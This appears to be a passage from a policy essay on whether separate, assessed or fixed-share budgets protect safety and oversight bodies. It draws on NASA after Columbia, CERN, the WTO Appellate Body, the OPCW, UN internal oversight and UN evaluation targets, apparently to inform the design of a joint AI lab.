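The funding arrangement also stayed much the same while the reviews of NASA's culture changed. GAO's *Space Shuttle* (1996) reported that NASA had an open culture in which most staff felt encouraged to discuss safety concerns. If both GAO and the Board in 2003 were right, something other than the source of funds had made the culture worse. But GAO may have been too generous. NASA told the Board in early briefings that any employee could stop an operation, and the Board concluded that this was not true in practice.

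The Board was confident partly because other organizations had done better. The US Navy's submarine safety and nuclear reactor programmes keep technical and funding authority for safety away from programme managers, and the nuclear fleet had run for more than 5,500 reactor-years without a reactor accident. The Aerospace Corporation, which checks launches for the Air Force, had helped reduce the failure rate of those launches to 2.9 per cent, compared with 14.6 per cent for commercial launches.

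These comparisons cannot isolate the effect of funding, because the Navy's reactor programme also trains its people constantly, encourages dissent and keeps its director for at least eight years. Representative Ralph Hall objected to the comparison because submarines were in routine operation, while the Board itself insisted that the Shuttle was still experimental. The Board answered that no comparison would be perfect, but that the Navy's practices still held useful lessons.

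When asked how much funding had contributed to the accident, Gehman said that squeezed budgets were one factor and that the Board had not weighed the factors against each other. Paying safety staff through the programme probably weakened their analysis and made them easier to ignore, but nothing in the record shows that separate funding alone would have saved Columbia.

### What NASA built

NASA announced a new safety centre at its Langley site in Virginia before the Board published its report. This became the NASA Engineering and Safety Center, which independently tests and analyses difficult technical problems. Gehman told the House Committee on Science that the plans did not exactly match what the Board had recommended. Sheila Widnall, another Board member, saw the centre as more like a research organization, useful but separate from the body that would oversee operations.

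After the Board's report, NASA created "technical authorities", officials for engineering, safety and health who are supposed to judge technical questions independently of the programmes. NASA's *FY 2026 President's Budget Request Summary* (2025) shows that their money comes from the Safety, Security, and Mission Services account. Human spaceflight programmes have separate accounts, so their managers no longer decide how much to spend on technical authorities.

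Within that account, a line called Agency Technical Authority pays for the work of the chief engineer, the headquarters safety office, the chief medical officer and the Engineering and Safety Center. It received $196.1 million in 2024, about 6 per cent of the account's total. A larger line pays for the technical authority that headquarters delegates to the centres, along with laboratories and the general running of the centres. The account's name suggests a greater focus on safety than it has, because most of the money goes on things like computers, buildings and procurement.

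Some safety and programme jobs remained combined after the funding moved. GAO's *NASA Human Space Exploration* (2017) examined the programmes building a new Moon rocket, its crew capsule and their ground systems. The officials acting as technical authorities for engineering and safety across these programmes also held programme positions, in which they managed resources and faced cost and schedule pressure. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board had tried to rule out this arrangement in 2003.

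NASA replied that people understood the arrangement and that it had worked. The agency only partly accepted GAO's recommendation, but separated the engineering roles in February 2018 and the safety roles in March 2019, as the programmes moved towards testing.

### The budgets of 2025 to 2027

The new system had taken control of safety money away from programme managers, but the 2026 budget request showed that the White House and NASA's leaders could still cut it. The figures below are from NASA, in millions of dollars.

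| Budget item | 2024 | 2026 request | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| NASA total | 24,877.0 | 18,809.1 | −24% |
| Exploration | 7,648.0 | 8,312.9 | +9% |
| Safety, Security, and Mission Services | 3,131.0 | 2,118.3 | −32% |
| Agency Technical Authority | 196.1 | 69.6 | −65% |
| Center Engineering, Safety, and Operations | 892.2 | 550.7 | −38% |
| Inspector General | 48.1 | 40.7 | −15% |

Agency Technical Authority would have lost nearly two-thirds of its money, while Exploration, which pays for the Moon rocket and capsule, would have received more. If Exploration had still been paying for its own safety oversight, its larger budget might have protected the safety staff, although its managers could also have cut them. NASA described the change as a consolidation. It also planned to reorganize the technical authorities by mission instead of by centre, which could bring them closer to the programmes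 again, depending on who manages and pays them.

NASA's *FY 2026 Budget Technical Supplement* includes a plan to "significantly reduce and restructure" the Engineering and Safety Center and the programme that independently checks mission software, according to an outside reader's notes. By the reader's count, the headquarters safety office's contribution to software checking would fall from $39.2 million to $9.9 million, while contributions from the mission directorates would fall less steeply. If so, the missions would pay a larger share of the cost of checking their own software.

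Congress rejected most of the cut to the wider account, Safety, Security, and Mission Services. The Congressional Research Service (2026) reports that the account received $3,000 million for 2026, out of $24,438 million for NASA as a whole. A later update by the Service puts the 2025 figure at $3,061 million, so the account shrank by about 2 per cent.

NASA divides up its money in a spending plan, so that total doesn't show how much the technical authorities will get. As of 20 April 2026, NASA had not released the plan for that year, according to the House Science Committee's *A Review of the President's Budget Request* (2026). The inspector general has a separate account, which Congress restored to $47 million. That figure appears in the public budget tables, but the technical authorities' money is inside an account 15 times as large.

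NASA may also have started making cuts before Congress decided. Staff of the House Science Committee Democrats (2026) say that numerous whistleblowers had heard from their managers, or had seen for themselves, that the agency was carrying out the 2026 budget request. The report is partisan and relies on unnamed sources, and its examples concern NASA's science work, so it is weak evidence about the safety offices.

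NASA lost about 4,000 civil servants in 2025, nearly 22 per cent of the total, and GAO found that 25 of 36 projects had reported effects from the losses. In February 2026 NASA's administrator announced plans to start hiring again and fill skill gaps. Restoring funding does not bring back the engineers who have left, and their replacements may take years to learn the systems well enough to challenge a programme's own experts.

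The White House requested $18.829 billion for NASA for 2027, 23 per cent less than Congress had provided for 2026. In the previous year's request, it had already planned $69.6 million a year for Agency Technical Authority from 2026 to 2030, so the proposed cut was meant to last.

### CERN's safety unit

CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, is closer in legal form to a joint AI lab because its member states fund and govern it together. Its health, safety and environment (HSE) unit sets safety rules, conducts inspections and monitors radiation. The unit has long reported directly to the Director-General rather than to the departments that build and operate the accelerators. Line managers remain responsible for safety in their areas. Departments and large experiments also have their own safety officers, who work alongside the people they advise.

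CERN's safety unit, HSE, gets its money from CERN's common budget. The Director-General proposes this budget, a finance committee of member states examines it, and the CERN Council, where the member states also sit, approves it. HSE does not have to sell inspections to the accelerator departments, as NASA's centres once sold safety services to the Shuttle programme. But the Director-General, who decides what to request for HSE, also has to keep the accelerators running. CERN publishes little about how much HSE asks for, what it receives or whether anybody has cut its request, so it is hard to tell how well its money is protected.

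France and Switzerland, CERN's host states, provide an outside check. CERN is a treaty organization with legal immunities, so national regulators cannot simply treat it like a local company. Under an agreement the three signed in 2010, the French and Swiss radiation safety authorities jointly review CERN's arrangements and visit its sites. These inspectors work for national authorities, so CERN's Director-General cannot shrink their teams. The agreement mainly covers radiation, however, so CERN probably relies more on its own unit for hazards such as fire, electricity and liquid helium.

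## Does an assessed budget line protect a safety body from member states?

An assessed budget line means a safety body no longer needs managers to agree to pay for its inspections, as NASA's safety offices and some of the UN's auditors once did. But member states still approve the budget and pay the dues, so they can hurt the body by cutting its budget or withholding their dues.

Three of the four bodies discussed here judge or investigate states rather than the organization they belong to. They are still good tests of whether an assessed budget line offers protection, because some states strongly wanted to weaken them and publicly tried to. The fourth, the UN's internal oversight office (OIOS), lost posts even though nobody seems to have been targeting it.

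### The United States and the WTO budget

At the World Trade Organization (WTO), a panel rules on a trade dispute, and either side can then appeal to the Appellate Body, which has seven seats and needs at least three members to hear a case. The WTO's ordinary budget funds the Appellate Body, and each state's dues depend on its share of international trade. The United States is the largest contributor. It paid about 22.7 million Swiss francs in 2018, or 11.6 per cent of the budget, according to Malay Mail.

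The US had complained about the WTO's Appellate Body under three presidents, mainly because it thought the judges were creating obligations it had never agreed to. From 2017 it blocked every new appointment, and by November 2019 only three members were left. Kanth (2019), in *US creates "new normal" on use of funds for AB members*, reports that on 12 November the US also blocked the WTO's budget for 2020 and 2021, citing irregularities in spending on Appellate Body members.

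Part of the complaint was about pay. According to the USTR, the US government's trade office, each member received a monthly retainer of about 9,415 francs, plus a fee for each day worked. Former members who stayed on to finish a case kept receiving the retainer. In BNN Bloomberg's *U.S. Criticizes WTO Fees in New Threat to the Trade Organization*, the deputy US trade representative says members earned more than 300,000 francs a year and argues that the system gave them a reason to spend longer on appeals.

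This argument had some merit. Van den Bossche, a former chair of the Appellate Body, thinks in *The Demise of the WTO Appellate Body* (2021) that full-time contracts would probably have cost the WTO less than retainers and daily fees. But the US offer that followed capped Appellate Body members' total pay without changing how the WTO calculated it.

After talks with the WTO's director-general, the US said it would accept a 2020 budget of 197.2 million francs if the WTO spent no more than 100,000 francs on Appellate Body members' pay, a cut of 87 per cent, and no more than 100,000 francs from the Appellate Body's operating fund, a cut of 95 per cent. The European Union, China, India and Turkey initially said they would not support this, according to Bloomberg (2019). The budget committee accepted it on 5 December, and the General Council, where all members sit, approved the budget later that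 month.

The deal left the Appellate Body's pay line at 791,000 francs, and the WTO was to replenish the operating fund with 2 million. But it limited how much of this money the WTO Secretariat could spend "until Members decide otherwise." Members decide by consensus, so any single state could keep the limit in place for as long as it wanted. By blocking one budget, the US gained a veto over the Appellate Body's spending in later years too.

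The two lines came to about 2.8 million francs, or 1.4 per cent of the budget. To cut them, the US threatened the rest of the budget, including the salaries of about 650 staff who did not know whether they would have jobs in January. The threat worked because other governments wanted the WTO to stay open, and it was a fairly small concession to give up money for a court that was about to stop hearing new appeals anyway.

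The American veto over the budget came from custom more than law. The treaty did not force other members to give in, because it allows the General Council to adopt a budget by a two-thirds majority that includes more than half of all members. South Centre's *WTO Reform Proposals on Decision Making* (2026) explains that consensus exists when no member present formally objects, and that members can still vote when they cannot reach it. But according to Van den Bossche, the General Council has voted only a handful of times since 1995, and never on dispute settlement.

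The other members may have had good reasons to respect the custom of consensus. The US had reportedly threatened both to block the budget and to stop paying its dues. If the others had outvoted it, they might have secured 2.8 million francs for the Appellate Body but lost about 22.7 million, roughly eight times as much, from the WTO's income. A right to outvote the largest contributor is worth less if that contributor can respond by withholding its dues. Each member also benefits from the consensus rule when its own interests are at stake.

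The WTO's accounting rules also made the Appellate Body's funding an easy target for the US. They require the organization to identify spending on the Appellate Body separately, and the budget committee to make a specific recommendation about it. This gave the US two budget lines to single out, which would have been harder if the money had been part of a larger legal budget. But the same rules also make it harder for the director-general to cut the money without anyone noticing.

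### What the cap added to the empty seats

The 87 per cent cut nearly matched the share of members the Appellate Body had already lost. The pay line was based on a full bench of seven, each on a retainer of 9,415 francs a month, or about 113,000 francs a year, for a total of 791,000. After two terms ended on 10 December 2019, only Hong Zhao of China remained, and her term ran until 30 November 2020. Her retainer for those eleven months of 2020 would have cost about 104,000 francs, just over the cap.

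Kanth reports that envoys feared the WTO would break its contract with Zhao, and describes the whole 791,000 francs as owed to her, which cannot be right by the American figures. The cap left her retainer slightly short and left nothing in that budget line for former members still working on appeals.

The cap might therefore have stopped them from finishing their cases. The most contentious was a complaint by Honduras and the Dominican Republic about Australia's rules on plain tobacco packaging. A source told Kanth that nobody could finish it for 100,000 francs, but the Appellate Body still issued its reports on the case in June 2020. Van den Bossche (2022), in *Is there a Future for the WTO Appellate Body*, counts 13 appeals pending when the bench emptied, of which the Appellate Body completed three. The other ten seem to have gone unfinished for a reason unrelated to the cap, since members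 had agreed to let former judges finish only cases in which they had already held hearings.

The Appellate Body also lost its staff. *WTO Dispute Settlement* (Stewart, 2020) reports that the director-general had temporarily moved 23 of them to other divisions by March 2020. In July, their director became head of a new division for knowledge management and academic outreach. The WTO's *Annual Report 2021* (2021) lists no posts for the Appellate Body's secretariat at the end of 2020, although the secretariat still appears on the organization chart.

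Stewart attributes the moves to both the reduced budget and the lack of work. The lack of work probably mattered more, because the capped lines paid for members' retainers, daily expenses and operating costs, not staff salaries. A director-general with 23 idle lawyers and assistants would have wanted to use them elsewhere under any budget.

Most of the damage to the WTO's court system came from vacancies on its Appellate Body. A government that loses before a panel can now appeal to a body with no judges, which keeps the ruling from becoming binding. Governments brought 39 new disputes in 2018 and only 5 in 2020. The number would probably have fallen even with the full 2.8 million francs in funding. Van den Bossche calls the blocked appointments the immediate cause of the crisis, and the drop in new disputes supports his view.

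The cap would have done more harm if the Appellate Body had recovered. The US was already blocking appointments, and the cap gave it a second way to obstruct the body. More than 120 members wanted to restart appointments. If they had found a way to appoint seven judges by majority vote in 2020, the new judges would have had 100,000 francs to share, or about 14,000 each, compared with a normal retainer of 113,000. They would have needed American consent to get any more.

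Members could use arbitration in place of appeals, but the deal also required that arbitrators be paid only from the WTO's own budget, at the rates for panel members and without a retainer. This prevented governments that wanted a better-paid court from financing one themselves. When the EU, China and others then set up an interim appeals system based on arbitration, the US objected to spending WTO money on it. If the WTO had accepted both the payment condition and the US objection, the interim system would have had no way to pay its arbitrators.

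The US could also repeat the tactic. Kanth (2020), in *US and other developed countries block WTO's annual budget*, reports that the US and other rich members held up the 2021 budget the following autumn, partly over money for dispute settlement. The WTO still got a 2021 budget of 197.2 million francs. A safety body that depended on such a budget would face this threat every time the budget came up, and its director would know which governments to avoid offending in the months beforehand.

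The WTO has a very different rule for rulings. It adopts a ruling unless every member, including the winner, agrees to reject it, and Van den Bossche says members have never rejected one. If a safety body's budget worked like that, a single friendly state could protect it, but could do so even if the body were wasteful.

### Outvoting the opponents

In June 2018 members of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) voted 82 to 24 to let it name those responsible for chemical attacks in Syria. The OPCW polices the treaty banning chemical weapons, and its inspectors in Syria had previously established whether someone had used them, but not who. Russia, Syria's ally, objected that only the UN Security Council, where Russia has a veto, could assign blame.

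The new Investigation and Identification Team needed funding in the budget, which gave Russia another chance to stop it. In November 2018 the members voted 99 to 27 to adopt a 2019 budget of about €70 million that included money for the team. A year later they voted 106 to 19 to adopt the 2020 budget, which also funded the team.

The voting rule explains most of the difference from the WTO, where, under the usual practice, a single member can block the budget. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, members must first seek consensus, but if they haven't reached it after 24 hours, two-thirds of those present and voting can decide. Abstentions don't count. In 2018, 126 states voted for or against the budget, so the opponents needed 43 votes to block it and had 27. In 2019 they needed 42 and had 19.

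Funding the team through the general budget probably helped too, because a state that wanted to vote against the investigators also had to vote against the money for inspecting chemical plants and checking the destruction of weapons. At the WTO, this kind of bundling worked against the Appellate Body, because a state could threaten to block the whole budget unless its demands were met. When a majority can pass the budget, opponents don't have that leverage, and voting no only makes them look hostile to the organization's ordinary work.

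In its first report, delivered in April 2020, the team found reasonable grounds to believe that the Syrian air force had used chemical weapons on the town of Ltamenah three times in March 2017. So the opponents had failed to remove the team from the budget or to stop it from publishing findings they would dislike.

Russia had little financial leverage, however, because it owed less than 3 per cent of the OPCW's dues. The United States, which owed about 22 per cent, supported the investigators. The votes show that a two-thirds rule can protect a body from a determined minority, but the majority might not have held if the largest payer had opposed the investigators.

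In December 2016 the UN General Assembly voted 105 to 15, with 52 abstentions, to create the International, Impartial and Independent Mechanism, which collects evidence of serious crimes in Syria for use in prosecutions. At first the mechanism relied on voluntary contributions from supportive governments. Its opponents could not cut that money, but the mechanism had to keep asking for it, and donors could lose interest as the war continued.

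The Assembly moved the mechanism into the regular budget for 2020. Russia, which considered the mechanism illegitimate, proposed amendments against the funding during the December 2019 negotiations, but lost. Budget questions in the Assembly need a two-thirds majority of those voting, and the vote that created the mechanism had exceeded that, with seven votes in favour for every vote against. The 52 abstentions in that vote did not count toward the total, though they might have been decisive if the rule had required two-thirds of all members.

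Winning the vote changed the mechanism's risks. Russia and Syria now owed part of its cost, and Russia responded that it would review its future payments to the UN. The mechanism also became subject to the Secretariat's hiring freezes and savings targets. The United Nations' *Revised estimates relating to the proposed programme budget for 2026* (2025) includes it among the units whose needs the Secretary-General revised to save money. The mechanism might have avoided that with voluntary funding, if donors had stayed generous.

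The Syria mechanism is also less protected from management than OIOS is, because OIOS has its own section of the UN budget. The Syria mechanism shares a section with the UN's lawyers and a similar mechanism for Myanmar, so the rule on transfers between sections does not stop management from moving its money to them.

The largest payer can weaken other states' power to outvote it by threatening to withhold money, even if the voting rule stays the same. In 1985 the US Congress decided to limit American payments to 20 per cent of the UN budget, down from the 25 per cent the US then owed, unless states got votes on the budget in proportion to their dues. The General Assembly kept equal votes, but under this pressure it adopted a new budget procedure in December 1986 that urged members to seek the broadest possible agreement. Members have usually settled the budget by consensus since then.

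### A cut shared by everyone

A safety body can also lose money in general budget cuts, even if no member state opposes it. In March 2025 the UN Secretary-General launched UN80, the programme of savings and reforms behind the 2026 budget cuts. The regular budget was to lose 18.8 per cent of its posts. The support account, which pays for headquarters staff who assist peacekeeping missions, was to lose 11.2 per cent of its money and 13.5 per cent of its posts.

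OIOS stood to lose 41 posts across the regular budget and the support account. It would lose 17.2 per cent of its regular-budget posts, a slightly smaller share than the regular budget as a whole would lose, and 14.2 per cent of its support-account posts, a slightly larger share than that account as a whole would lose. The breakdown below comes from the Independent Audit Advisory Committee (IAAC).

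| Part of OIOS | Posts before | Posts to be cut | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal audit | 113 | 21 | 18.6% |
| Inspection and evaluation | 35 | 5 | 14.3% |
| Investigations | 97 | 13 | 13.4% |
| Direction and support | 19 | 2 | 10.5% |
| Total | 264 | 41 | 15.5% |

OIOS told the IAAC that it had put investigations ahead of audit and evaluation because investigations mattered more to the UN's reputation and operations. So it had some say over where the cuts fell, but the Secretariat-wide savings targets determined their size. The table covers only posts paid for from dues. OIOS had another 46 with extrabudgetary funding, some of it from the clients it audits. A deep enough cut to the dues-funded posts could therefore make the office more dependent on its clients, even if the clients did nothing.

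Earlier in 2025, the Independent Audit Advisory Committee had endorsed a budget for OIOS of $75.8 million from all sources, 4 per cent more than the previous year. The regular-budget part was almost flat, at $26.3 million. OIOS had calculated that its audit division needed five more posts to cover the UN's risks as planned, but it did not request them. Instead, it intended to fill vacancies, narrow some audits and share work between teams.

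A few months later, the IAAC let the much smaller budget pass, but it warned of burnout among investigators and asked OIOS to state which risks it would no longer cover. This was useful advice, but the committee had told OIOS for years to base its budget on risk, and was now accepting one based on what the UN wanted to save.

Meanwhile, complaints were increasing. OIOS took in 1,765 investigation cases in 2023, 1,848 in 2024 and a record 2,051 in 2025, according to the Independent Audit Advisory Committee. If all 13 investigation posts are cut, the 2025 caseload would rise from about 21 cases per post to about 24. These figures overstate each investigator's workload, because OIOS refers or files away many complaints without a full investigation. Investigators had also become faster, taking an average of 10.6 months to finish a case by early 2026, but the backlog kept growing, and OIOS expected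 the reforms themselves to produce more complaints.

The audit division planned to pause audits of some offices in 2026 and resume them in 2027, giving the offices time to reorganize and the new controls time to take effect. The IAAC cautioned that reorganization could create new risks in those offices and told OIOS to keep monitoring them. It also suspected that the division was no longer meeting its target of covering high risks within three years and medium risks within five.

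There is a decent case for subjecting the auditors to the same budget cuts as everyone else. A state that wants to punish them has to find a majority willing to cut the whole organization just to remove 41 people. An organization with fewer staff may also need fewer auditors, and OIOS would have lost a slightly smaller share of its posts than the regular budget as a whole. If it had been exempt, other departments would have had to find the savings.

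The need for oversight does not fall in proportion to the payroll. Closing offices, moving staff and merging payroll systems all create chances for mistakes and fraud, and people who lose their jobs tend to file more complaints. A uniform percentage cut does not account for this, and it reduces oversight for managers who want less of it without anyone having to ask.

The member states had little time to consider any of this. The ACABQ, their advisory committee on the budget, published its 700-page report just before they took up the cuts on 1 December 2025. Camelli (2025), in *How to Make Sense of the ACABQ Report on UN80*, calculates that the ACABQ endorsed reductions of about $576 million and more than 2,600 posts, with net changes of less than $5 million. He advises states not to reopen decisions about individual posts, because doing so could unsettle the whole package.

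This was sensible advice for a government that wanted a budget by January, but it left a state worried about the auditors with almost no opportunity to act. In the final figures for the peacekeeping year that ended in June 2026, OIOS kept the same $34.3 million, but its support-account posts fell from 148 to 127, the full reduction the Secretary-General had requested.

The request for the year to June 2027 started from the reduced level. It covered 129 support-account posts, the 127 that had survived and 2 for a new mission in Haiti, and the IAAC supported it. The Assembly usually settles the regular budget in the last days of December, so the figures for 2027 were still open at the start of December 2026. Unless the Assembly restores posts, the size to which the UN cut its auditing office in an emergency will become the office's normal size.

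### Dues that arrive late or not at all

Even if the Assembly approves every post a safety body asks for, the body can still be left without inspectors if states do not pay their dues. Unpaid dues at the end of 2025 were $1.6 billion, equal to 46 per cent of the regular budget for 2026. Total arrears are more than $6.5 billion, nearly twice that budget.

States can do this because the UN has few ways to make them pay. Its main sanction is in Article 19 of the Charter, under which a state loses its vote in the Assembly once it owes as much as its dues for the previous two full years. The United States owes 22 per cent of the regular budget, or roughly $760 million of the $3.45 billion for 2026. At that rate it could fall about $1.5 billion behind and still vote on how many auditors the UN should have. (The real calculation also counts peacekeeping dues, which makes both the debt and the limit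 larger.)

A state that pays in December instead of January risks even less, because it never gets close to two years behind. But its money arrives too late to pay an investigator in June.

Because all regular dues go into one pool, a state cannot cut off funding to a single body just by withholding its share of that body's cost. But a shortage this large affects every body funded from the pool, including the UN Office of Internal Oversight Services (OIOS). *Activities of the Office of Internal Oversight Services* (OIOS, 2025) reports that in 2023 the office found critical gaps in its capacity to investigate misconduct. It asked for more positions, and the General Assembly approved them. By mid-2025 it had still not filled most of them, because member states had not supplied the cash and hiring was restricted.

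Audits and evaluations suffered as well. OIOS issued 37 of the 41 audit reports it had planned for 2024, nine of them late. It aims to evaluate every programme every eight years, but now takes longer. It has also skipped some of the reviews it normally does three years after an evaluation to see whether anything changed. Evaluators now collect more of their information remotely, which makes it harder to hear from the people the programmes are supposed to help.

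Offices cut new hiring and travel first because most of their money is already committed to staff. An office with a budget of $10 million might spend $8.5 million on current staff, $1 million on filling vacancies and $500,000 on travel. If the cash falls 10 per cent short, the office can't dismiss a tenth of its staff overnight, so it saves the $1 million by leaving every vacancy open. A 15 per cent shortage would use up the travel money too, and inspectors would have to work from their desks.

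An empty post is then easier to abolish. The ACABQ advised the UN to use up vacancies before eliminating occupied posts, which is more humane. But Camelli points out that it treated vacancies mainly as spare capacity, when the UN may have been unable to afford to fill some of them. A safety body that lacks the cash to fill a post can therefore lose the post because it is vacant. Within months of reporting its unfilled investigator positions, OIOS faced the loss of 13 investigation posts. The published figures don't show whether these were the unfilled ones.

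Camelli also criticizes the ACABQ for not saying whether it sees the shortage as temporary, in which case larger buffers might help, or as permanent, in which case the UN needs rules for when the money runs out. The Assembly's change to the credit rules in June 2026 does not make member states pay on time or establish who should receive less when they don't.

Management makes that decision and also runs the hiring freeze. Most OIOS posts have assessed funding so that the offices it audits cannot withhold its money, but when member states fail to pay, the Secretariat regains that power. Nothing suggests that the Secretariat used the freeze to punish OIOS, since other departments had to stop hiring too. But if OIOS needs an exemption to hire an investigator, it has to ask the management it audits.

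## Does a fixed share of the budget guarantee enough money?

In the UN's cuts for 2026, a general savings target determined how many posts the oversight office would lose. With a fixed share, a formula sets the safety body's budget instead:

safety budget = share × base

The base is the sum the percentage applies to, such as the organization's total spending. It matters as much as the percentage, because anyone who can change the base can shrink the safety body's budget without changing the percentage.

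### What goes into the base

The invented organization with a common budget of $400 million gave its safety body $20 million, or 5 per cent. If the members made that 5 per cent a rule, they would have to decide which spending counted as part of the budget. If the director then moved $100 million of building costs into a separate fund that the rule didn't cover, the safety body would get 5 per cent of $300 million. It would lose $5 million without anybody voting for a cut.

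The members would also have to choose whether to base the share on planned or actual spending. If they used the planned budget, the inspectors would know before the year began how much they would get. Actual spending is harder for management to manipulate in advance, but nobody knows the figure until the year is over. If the organization spent only 92 per cent of its budget, as the UN did in 2024, the inspectors' share would be $18.4 million based on actual spending, instead of $20 million based on the planned budget. Using the previous year's actual spending avoids the guesswork, but the figure is always a year out of date.

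Someone also has to decide which expenses count as safety. If the rule promises 5 per cent to "safety" and not to a named body, the director could count $3 million of routine tests by the project's own engineers toward that share. The independent inspectors would then get $17 million instead of $20 million, and the organization would still report that it had met its target.

A floor, meaning a minimum amount of money, limits the damage when the organization's overall budget falls. Suppose a safety body has $20 million, which pays for the 40 inspections it thinks necessary if each costs $500,000. The organization then loses a fifth of its budget and reorganizes to save money, which creates new risks and raises the number of necessary inspections to 50.

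| Rule | Safety budget | Inspections it pays for | Share of the 50 needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% of this year's spending | $16 million | 32 | 64% |
| 5%, but never less than $18 million | $18 million | 36 | 72% |
| 5% of last year's spending | $20 million | 40 | 80% |
| Whatever 50 inspections cost | $25 million | 50 | 100% |

Using last year's spending looks better than the floor here, but only for a year, after which the safety body would also drop to $16 million. To pay for all 50 inspections from the smaller budget, the members would have to raise the share to 7.8 per cent while every other department was losing funding.

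The same formula can also give a safety body too much money. If the budget grew by a fifth and the risks stayed the same, the inspectors would get $24 million for $20 million of work.

### One per cent for evaluation

Several UN agencies use a percentage of their budgets to fund evaluations of whether their programmes work. Evaluators cannot stop a project, but they publish findings that managers may dislike, so they need some of the same protection as auditors.

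UNDP, the UN's development agency, has the most detailed rule of the three agencies compared here. In its evaluation policy for 2025 to 2030, UNDP (2025) says it "will aim to allocate" 1 per cent of its programme resources to evaluation each year, with 0.3 per cent reserved for its Independent Evaluation Office. UNICEF, the children's agency, also aims for 1 per cent of programme spending. In 2024, UNFPA, the reproductive health agency, adopted a target of 1 to 1.6 per cent.

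All three have fallen short. UNDP spent 0.83 per cent in 2024, according to its *Management Commentaries on the 2024 Annual Report on Evaluation* (2025). UNICEF (2026) reports that it stayed below 1 per cent from 2022 to 2025. UNFPA's *Annual Report on the evaluation function 2025* (2026) reports 0.85 per cent, and financing was the only one of its ten evaluation targets that the agency missed.

| Agency and year | Target | Actual share | Amount spent |
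|---|---|---|---|
| UNDP, 2024 | 1%, including 0.3% for the independent office | 0.83% | $40.6 million |
| UNICEF, 2025 | 1% | Below 1% | – |
| UNFPA, 2025 | 1–1.6% | 0.85% | $10.7 million |

At UNDP, most of the shortfall was in the money that managers control. The Independent Evaluation Office spent $13.85 million in 2024, or 95 per cent of what a 0.3 per cent share of that year's programme spending would have given it. The rest of the organization spent $26.7 million on evaluation, only 79 per cent of what the remaining 0.7 per cent would have provided. Reserving part of the evaluation budget for a named office seems to have helped, though one year's figures are not enough to prove it.

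The 1 per cent target also makes UNDP's evaluation look more independent than it is. About two-thirds of the spending goes to country offices and other units, which hire outside consultants to evaluate their own programmes. An independent review published by UNDP (2024) reports concerns that managers can interfere with these evaluations more easily than with those by the central office.

Donors also influence how the money is spent. Some insist on a separate evaluation of each project they fund, and UNDP's guidelines require other project evaluations. In 2024, 87 per cent of the evaluations completed by UNDP's units covered single projects, even though the agency wanted more studies of whole programmes. Fixing the share of the budget spent on evaluation does not ensure that the money goes to the riskiest work.

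### Who does the counting

The share UNDP spent on evaluation rose from 0.57 per cent in 2020 to 0.83 per cent in 2024. Over the same period, staff costs in country offices more than doubled, from $5.4 million to $11.9 million, which accounts for 44 per cent of the increase in total evaluation spending. UNDP also changed its method of counting. Some of the extra staff probably did useful evaluation work, but an agency can raise its share just by attributing more of its employees' time to evaluation.

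UNFPA's evaluation spending outside the central office also jumped, from $2.94 million in 2017 to $4.17 million in 2018, according to its *Annual report on the evaluation function, 2024* (2025). UNFPA attributes most of that increase to better costing methods. The overall share for evaluation rose from 0.83 to 0.96 per cent that year, so much of the apparent progress came from counting work that was already being done.

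UNICEF has had the opposite problem, with offices recording other costs as evaluation. It says that staff have become more accurate, but that inconsistent coding still makes it hard to compare offices. The *Management response to the annual report for 2025 on the evaluation function* (2026) accepts that reported spending was below 1 per cent, but denies that a mismatch between spending and the number of evaluations shows a lack of commitment. This may be true, since a large evaluation can cost far more than a small one. But a percentage target is difficult to enforce when the organization is unsure which costs it has counted as evaluation.

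This can happen without dishonesty. A country officer who spends a third of her time monitoring projects and a tenth evaluating them has to enter a number on a form, and her managers would like it to be high.

### When money is short

A target can do little to protect an independent office, as UNFPA's figures from the pandemic show. In 2020 the agency's programme spending rose by 10 per cent, so a strict share would have given the evaluators more money. Instead, UNFPA cut its planned evaluation spending by $1.11 million. The entire cut came from the central evaluation office, which lost 26 per cent of its planned $4.31 million. A smaller cut in 2021 also fell wholly on the central office.

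The central office's spending has not kept up with the agency's growth, either. It spent $4.23 million in 2018 and $4.46 million in 2024, while UNFPA's programme spending rose by 46 per cent. Its spending therefore fell from 0.48 to 0.35 per cent of programme spending. This decline is less visible in total evaluation spending because spending outside the central office grew faster.

In its latest round of savings, UNICEF set a benchmark of 25 per cent for cuts across the organization, but cut its central Evaluation Office's resources for 2026 to 2029 by more than that. It abolished or reassigned some evaluation posts and moved others to less secure funding, leaving fewer staff than its own policy requires. UNICEF now plans 23 global evaluations over four years, compared with 44 over the previous four, and still lacks an estimated $7.9 million to pay for them.

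The 1 per cent target did not prevent this, because it covers evaluation throughout UNICEF and because the agency has only promised to aim for it. Headquarters had exceeded 1 per cent in 2024 (UNICEF, 2025). The smaller plan may have advantages, since the evaluators chose its topics more carefully and published the cost. But UNICEF's report describes a gap between the available money and "critical evaluation priorities", so the office was not just dropping unnecessary work.

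The 2024 review of UNDP's policy praised tying the Independent Evaluation Office's budget to the previous year's programme spending, because the director no longer had to bargain with senior managers every year. It also recommended a minimum budget in case programme spending collapsed. The office fully agreed, but the 2025 policy does not set a minimum.

UNDP's evaluators have had some protection because their funding is a share of money for particular projects as well as core contributions, which donors give without tying them to a project. Core contributions fell from $581 million in 2024 to $442 million in 2025 (UNDP 2026). A share of core money alone would have fallen by 24 per cent, but the lost $139 million equalled only about 3 per cent of the previous year's programme spending.

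A stable budget does not guarantee that posts are filled. The Independent Evaluation Office had $13.74 million in 2025, almost as much as it had spent the year before, but it ended the year with 8 vacancies against 34 staff positions. UNDP's audit and investigations office, which receives an approved sum from the agency's institutional budget, had only 9 vacancies among 95 posts, according to UNDP's summary of its oversight offices (2026).

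### Courts with a constitutional share

A percentage can be harder to ignore when it is set in a constitution rather than in an agency's policy. Article 177 of Costa Rica's constitution requires the government's draft budget to give the judiciary at least 6 per cent of the ordinary revenue expected for the year. If that is more than the judiciary needs for its basic work, the budget office must list the difference separately with a plan for investing it, and the legislature decides what to do. The rule says what the percentage is a share of and how to handle a surplus, which most promises of a percentage leave out.

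Costa Rica added the 6 per cent rule for its judiciary in 1957. The judiciary has since taken on a detective force, and its budget also pays for prosecutors and public defenders. The same percentage now has to cover much more than the courts, so a generous share can become inadequate even if the government always pays it.

The country's courts have a good reputation for independence, but their funding is only one possible reason. Supreme Court judges serve eight-year terms that renew automatically unless two-thirds of all legislators vote against them. In 2012 legislators used that power, rather than the budget, against Fernando Cruz, a judge on the court's constitutional chamber, and some described the vote as a warning to the court. The chamber overturned the decision and Cruz kept his seat.

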